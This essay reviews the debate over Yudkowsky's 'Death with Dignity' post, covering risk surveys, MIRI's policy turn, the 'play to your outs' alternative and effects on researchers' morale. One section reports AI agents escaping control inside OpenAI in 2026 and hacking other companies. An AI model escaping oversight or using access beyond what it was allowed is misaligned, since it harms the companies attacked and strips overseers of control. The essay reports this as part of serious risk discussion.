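The survey went to about 117 people at several organisations, and the 44 who replied gave a median answer of 30%. The previous August, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed 135 safety and governance researchers for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%.

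Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a later poll of AI researchers in general, in which half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. The figures from these surveys aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, they suggest that Yudkowsky's view is far from typical, even among people who take the danger seriously.

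### The turn to governments

If alignment is hopeless in the time available, the obvious alternative is to persuade everyone to stop developing AI. In April 2022, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* noted a wave of proposals on LessWrong that looked more like political action than research. It advised caution because such plans affect everybody and are often hard to reverse.

Christiano was more positive in June. He thought it would be historically unusual for governments to restrict AI through ordinary politics, but he put the chance of it much higher than Yudkowsky put humanity's overall chance of survival. He added that only someone extremely confident about the details of politics should prefer a pivotal act by an AI company, and that Yudkowsky didn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence.

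In March 2023 Yudkowsky responded in *Time* to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training became more efficient. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

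His *Time* article was consistent with his earlier argument. In "AGI Ruin" he had argued that restraint only gains time unless progress stops everywhere, and in *Time* he called for it to stop everywhere. His view of the public had changed, at least slightly. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often responded to the danger by suggesting that nobody should build AGI, and he wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

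On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who put the risk from AI below 20% called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Another replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Whether threatening force makes sense depends on how much it would reduce the danger from AI and how much it would increase the danger of war. The first commenter asked for estimates of both, but nobody in the exchange gave any.

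In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained why the institute had turned to policy and communications. He still thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. But he wrote that events such as the release of ChatGPT had made more people, including policymakers, willing to discuss extinction, and that this offered "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act. He did not mention "Death with Dignity" as a reason. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI reported that it had become more pessimistic about alignment and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about an international agreement to stop AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to use that time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment.

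One commenter objected to the change, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

In the April post, Yudkowsky treated the building of AGI as more or less settled. MIRI has since made its warning more clearly conditional. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is extinction, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

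On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, gave away 1,000 electronic copies and said they needed everyone's help. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had described himself as trying a little less hard. This doesn't show that he now thinks survival is likely, but he has clearly found something he thinks is worth campaigning for.

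### Warnings and races in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test what Yudkowsky said about warnings. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave a partial public account only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incidents were much worse than its first announcements had implied.

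A reader of the April post would have expected roughly this sort of slow, incomplete disclosure. But Yudkowsky had imagined a speculative warning from somebody studying a system's internals, which managers could easily doubt. Here the agents had done visible damage and outsiders investigated, so the warning didn't simply vanish. The episode also somewhat supports Christiano's claim that dangerous behaviour will appear while people can still study it. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's managers understood the problem in May, or whether companies will learn enough from it.

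OpenAI then announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its AIs. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cite a *Financial Times* report, published about a week later, that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. This seems to have weakened OpenAI's safety checks, though other staff could have taken over the team's work, and Bilge and Miotti write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI. The rating also concerns what a model can do, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about evidence that a model was planning to deceive people.

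In September several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) dismissed the danger, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, Yudkowsky's argument fails at the start. But it is risky to be sure of that in a year when AI agents were hacking companies by themselves. People inside a leading laboratory can evidently sound the alarm in public, though the employees' statements don't show that this makes a company stop.

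The prediction about races is harder to check. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April it launched a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. OpenAI's announcement about critical capabilities came about four months later. The two descriptions don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that a leader's advantage can be shorter than the year Yudkowsky allowed Facebook. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped, so it remains untested whether a rival would go ahead if the leaders did.

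## Whether the framing motivates people or discourages them

Many of the post's critics more or less agreed that humanity's chances are terrible and that people should work to improve them, but they disliked being told to die with dignity. They worried about how the phrase affects people who hear it, a concern that would apply even if Yudkowsky's forecast were exactly right.

A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds and the best course of action, trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, and didn't want to survive and then remember having settled for less. The comment ended with a plan to think carefully, put on some rousing music and get to work.

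One of Yudkowsky's colleagues loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment. The colleague thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing touch with reality, AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation, and either attitude can go wrong if taken too far. The colleague advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and wouldn't have recommended "Death with Dignity" to everyone. This is sensible advice for individuals choosing an attitude, but it is less helpful for a slogan in the title of a widely read post, which also reaches people it doesn't suit.

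### Playing to your outs

Ladish suggested a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He got the idea from Eli Rose, who had told him how good players of the card game Magic: The Gathering behave when they are losing. They work out which cards could still win the game, known as their outs, and plan for one of them to turn up. Limiting the damage and taking small gains is tempting, but a player who is far enough behind will still lose that way.

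Suppose two of the 40 cards left in your deck would win the game, and you draw one card a turn. If you can survive for two draws, your chance of winning is just under 10%. Sacrificing most of what you have on the table to survive for a third draw raises it to nearly 15%. If you draw neither card, the sacrifice leaves you in a worse position, but you would have lost anyway.

Ladish thinks this strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He imagines such a patient as peaceful but no longer fighting, and a Magic player as careful and engaged. He also rejects Yudkowsky's advice not to set your heart on survival. Thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, and he believes people can hope for one while knowing it is unlikely.

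He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that his own phrase would help people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

His critics mostly attacked the comparison with cards. Magic players know what is in their own decks, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. One commenter feared that people would play to the outs they could think of and ruin others without noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that the known route offers a 1% chance of survival and routes nobody has thought of offer another 3%. A plan that doubles the first and halves the second cuts the total from 4% to 3.5%, but someone who counts only the known route will think the plan has doubled humanity's chances.

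Another commenter added that sometimes your out is that the next few turns go better than you expect, in which case ordinary good play is better than almost any plan built around a particular card. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard, but that raising dignity involves the same difficulty. He didn't know of any outs and was working on things that outs would probably require. This makes his version safer, but since a player who knows of no outs can't play to them, it also gives up much of what made the card game instructive.

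The slogan "play to your outs" might also encourage drastic plans. In a card game, any win is better than a loss. Outside games, as one reader pointed out, a painful measure might be worth taking for a 2% improvement in humanity's chances but not for 0.02%, yet someone following the slogan would take it in both cases if nothing better were available. Someone else observed that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. A few readers who conclude that extreme measures are necessary could therefore do more harm than the good done by many others whom the slogan encourages.

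Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, though having to spell out the warning frustrated him. He compared it to advising people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone. He also thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, because Aum's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

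Yudkowsky's phrase has attracted the same criticism. In *Death and Desperation*, a LessWrong user worries that "Death with Dignity" is making vulnerable people desperate, and that violence looks more appealing to people who feel threatened and out of options. Yudkowsky and Ladish both argue against violence. The danger seems to come mainly from the belief that everyone is about to die, which neither slogan can do much to change.

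One commenter objected that Ladish's advice to play to your outs might work for one person but not for a hundred without shared leadership, who would often work at cross-purposes. Yudkowsky's version does somewhat better here, because it steers people towards work that would be useful whichever surprise arrives. But the same commenter thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan too, and that it wasn't worth fighting the phrase's usual meaning. They suspected that readers liked Ladish's alternative mainly because it was less depressing.

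### The case for "dignity"

A commenter replying to Ladish gave the best defence of Yudkowsky's word "dignity". If, as far as you can tell, humanity has a 0% chance of survival under either of two plans, asking which is less likely to end in death doesn't help you choose. You may still be able to see that one plan is worth four units of dignity and the other three, and many such choices could add up to a real improvement. The commenter compared this to tidying a codebase when you don't know where the bugs are.

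This works only if people can judge dignity more reliably than tiny changes in the odds, which the commenter called the crux. They also need to understand dignity as acting sanely and caring whether humanity survives, rather than as avoiding a fuss. It is plausible that dignity is easier to judge than the odds in simple choices, such as whether to run a safety test or be honest about the result. This is much less plausible for a choice between two research programmes, where a researcher's sense of which is more dignified is probably just an opinion about which will work.

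In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, another LessWrong user defends Yudkowsky's substitute for the goal of survival by comparing it with false hope. Both can lead to bad decisions, the user argues, but persuading yourself that some plan will probably work does more harm because the false belief spreads. Someone determined to believe in a plan will also start making poor predictions about AI.

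That is a good argument for having a substitute goal, but not for calling it "dignity." A Magic player can also know exactly how bad the position is. One reader of the April post thought it would have done more good if Yudkowsky had written "heroism" instead throughout.

A commenter on the 60-second summary wasn't very worried about the risks, because they thought people who find the mindset harmful won't use it. But people can't always avoid a phrase that a founder of their field keeps using, or forget it once they have read it.

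Some readers preferred "dignity" because it is uncomfortable. One argued that people who face the prospect of death while AGI still seems some way off will be less likely to panic when AGI is close, when a miracle would depend on their being calm. The reader admitted to knowing basically nothing about psychology.

Another commenter thought the two slogans suited different moments. The commenter had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, which they dated to October 2017, but didn't want to feel that way hour by hour while working. They expected many people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings to do better daily work by thinking about outs. This is probably the most sensible way to settle the disagreement, since Ladish says he and Yudkowsky recommend the same actions.

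### What readers said it did to them

No survey of morale or burnout among alignment researchers seems to have isolated the post's effect. The evidence is testimony, mostly from LessWrong comments, and some of it suggests that the framing motivates people while some suggests that it discourages them.

One reader wrote that the post and a technical report on another alignment problem had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had finally convinced them to work on alignment. A second described the same experience and had decided to change the direction of their life. A third felt calmer and was glad of the post's frankness.

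Others took it badly. One reader said the post had brought them to tears. Another wrote that they couldn't face reality without feeling terrible and were going drinking. Ladish reported that, the day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him their motivation had suffered.

Most of this testimony is about Yudkowsky's pessimism, and little of it is about his choice of words. According to Ladish, the researcher blamed Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail, though Ladish was unsure how large the effect was. The reader who took up alignment was motivated by learning that no expert had the problem under control. A more cheerful slogan with the same forecast might have produced similar reactions.

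Distress is also different from lost motivation. The reader who cried didn't mention giving up, and asked for better guidance on mental health for people in the field. The reader guessed that such worries were badly hurting 10 to 40 per cent of AI researchers, but said they knew little about researchers' states of mind.

The timing makes the post's effect even harder to isolate. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* attributes that April's alarm to the post combined with a run of impressive results published by AI laboratories in the same fortnight. The Effective Altruism Forum post *feelings about the end of the world* describes someone who was in a low mood for a couple of months because AI was progressing faster than they had expected. The comments are also a skewed sample, since people who quietly lose interest in AI safety are unlikely to announce it on LessWrong.

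A climate activist said that despair had paralysed so many members of their movement that it became a main threat to the work, so the movement devoted events, training and whole task forces to preventing burnout. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to have the kind of hope that makes them act. This is one member's account of one movement, but if it is right, people can keep working without expecting to win, as Yudkowsky argues, and without giving up hope, as Ladish argues.

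### Advice for people who believed it

The *Quick Guide*, posted under the name Ruby, told readers to form their own view before panicking, to find a way to cope that didn't require false beliefs, and to allow weeks or months for the news to sink in. Even the most pessimistic forecasters thought there were years left, so nobody had to decide anything that week.

One comment shows why people needed this advice. A layperson who couldn't evaluate the technical arguments had gathered from LessWrong that they were going to die, and that dying with dignity meant quitting their job and borrowing money for an advanced degree in machine learning. Other commenters explained that funders gave grants for retraining and that there was plenty of useful work outside machine learning. Ruby added that nobody should take out loans because of what most LessWrong commenters seemed to believe.

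Also that April, Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, collected the many emotional strategies that people had published in response to Yudkowsky. They summarize his post without mentioning dying, reducing it to advice they think most people can accept, which is to try to be rational and, failing that, to follow good rules that prevent irresponsible action.

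The strategies they collected often conflict. One writer, TurnTrout, argues that a sad future doesn't oblige anyone to be glum about it, while Yudkowsky, in an older essay, defends sadness as a rational response to terrible things. Duncan Sabien suggests judging yourself by whether you did the best you could with what you had, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea but leaves out the phrase that put so many people off.

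Ruby published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2025, having decided that the earlier advice wasn't a full answer. By then Ruby had become a parent and wasn't sure the child would live to be a teenager. Ruby compares the feeling to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the disease.

The longer guide is mostly about tolerating unpleasant feelings. Ruby accepts changing them by making your beliefs more accurate or by improving the world, but rejects cheerful self-deception and constant distraction. In Ruby's view, people should let grief exist alongside good meals, friends and children. Like Yudkowsky, Ruby thinks people should push themselves less hard at the bottom of the success curve than in the middle.

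Ruby still hopes for a miracle and describes the work as "creating space for miracles", much as Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky warned at length about comfortable hope, but Ruby also notices the opposite temptation, which Yudkowsky's post barely covers. People may exaggerate the danger for comfort, because uncertainty is painful and bad news hurts less if they already expect the worst. Ruby guesses that humanity might have a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky and tries not to round it down to zero.

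In late 2025 Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, described how he copes himself. He gives three methods and doubts that they will work for anyone else:

- As a novelist, he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends a boring cliché, and declines to be one.
- He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him.
- He simply decides to stay sane, which in practice means not rehearsing the idea that he will fall apart.

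He insists that the last of these is a plan and doesn't require him to believe a convenient prediction about himself. He also says that people whose trouble comes from a shortage of some brain chemical may need medication more than clearer thinking.

One reader objected that avoiding madness isn't the only difficulty, because someone who had always hoped to leave a mark on the world may no longer know what a sane response would be. Someone replied that the base plan could be "Stay still, die quietly" until the person thought of something better. This is a much bleaker form of dignity than the April post's, in which giving up earns no points.

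*What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, is more practical. The two don't pay into retirement accounts, but they reject the suggestion that they should take out huge loans they would never have to repay. No bank would lend to them on those terms if they told it the truth, and they won't lie. They write that expecting annihilation needn't stop anyone from fighting it or living fully.

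### "Undignified" as a verdict

Even people who never adopted the mindset picked up the vocabulary. Calling a plan dignified can mean it is worth trying even though it probably won't work, and calling a failure undignified means people could easily have avoided it. Soares wrote that it would be "undignified for our world to die of antitrust law", and he called a different proposal as dignified as any other attempt to get around a hard problem. Karnofsky used "dignity" in the title of his more hopeful essay.

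A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found it upsetting to come across the term. A defender of the term apologised in reply and suggested that, if Soares and Yudkowsky kept using it, someone should explain how to make a web browser replace "dignity" with something sillier.

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, complained on LessWrong that he mostly didn't know what people meant when they called something "really undignified". He took it to mean that they would be a bit embarrassed to admit doing it, which isn't much of an argument. He wanted them to say something more specific.

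The replies gave two definitions of "undignified". Ben, a commenter, said that undignified acts damage your self-respect, such as lying to win an election you had hoped to win on your policies. Another commenter thought Xu was hearing a reference to Yudkowsky's post, and gave an example from their own writing. They had written that it would be undignified if AI took over because nobody had really tried off-policy probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity using text the model didn't write. In this playful sense, the word means roughly "an unfortunate error".

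Acting with dignity in the ordinary sense doesn't always maximise the log odds of survival. One participant pointed out that a dying patient may refuse resuscitation for the sake of dignity. Ben answered that Yudkowsky was using the ordinary concept and making a claim about what it requires of a civilisation.

Xu replied that he knew what the word meant, but objected that people's senses of dignity don't overlap much, especially outside LessWrong, so the word lets speakers avoid giving their reasons. This also weakens the best defence of Yudkowsky's framing. If two people disagree about which plan is more dignified, they will have to go back to arguing about what each plan would achieve. The objection doesn't apply to the sentence about probes, because it names the neglected experiment and the reason for trying it (it might just work).

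Yudkowsky still uses "dignity" in Ben's sense. In his account of how he copes, he writes that going insane because the world is ending would be "beneath my dignity". He is describing a standard he holds himself to, and he doesn't mention the odds.
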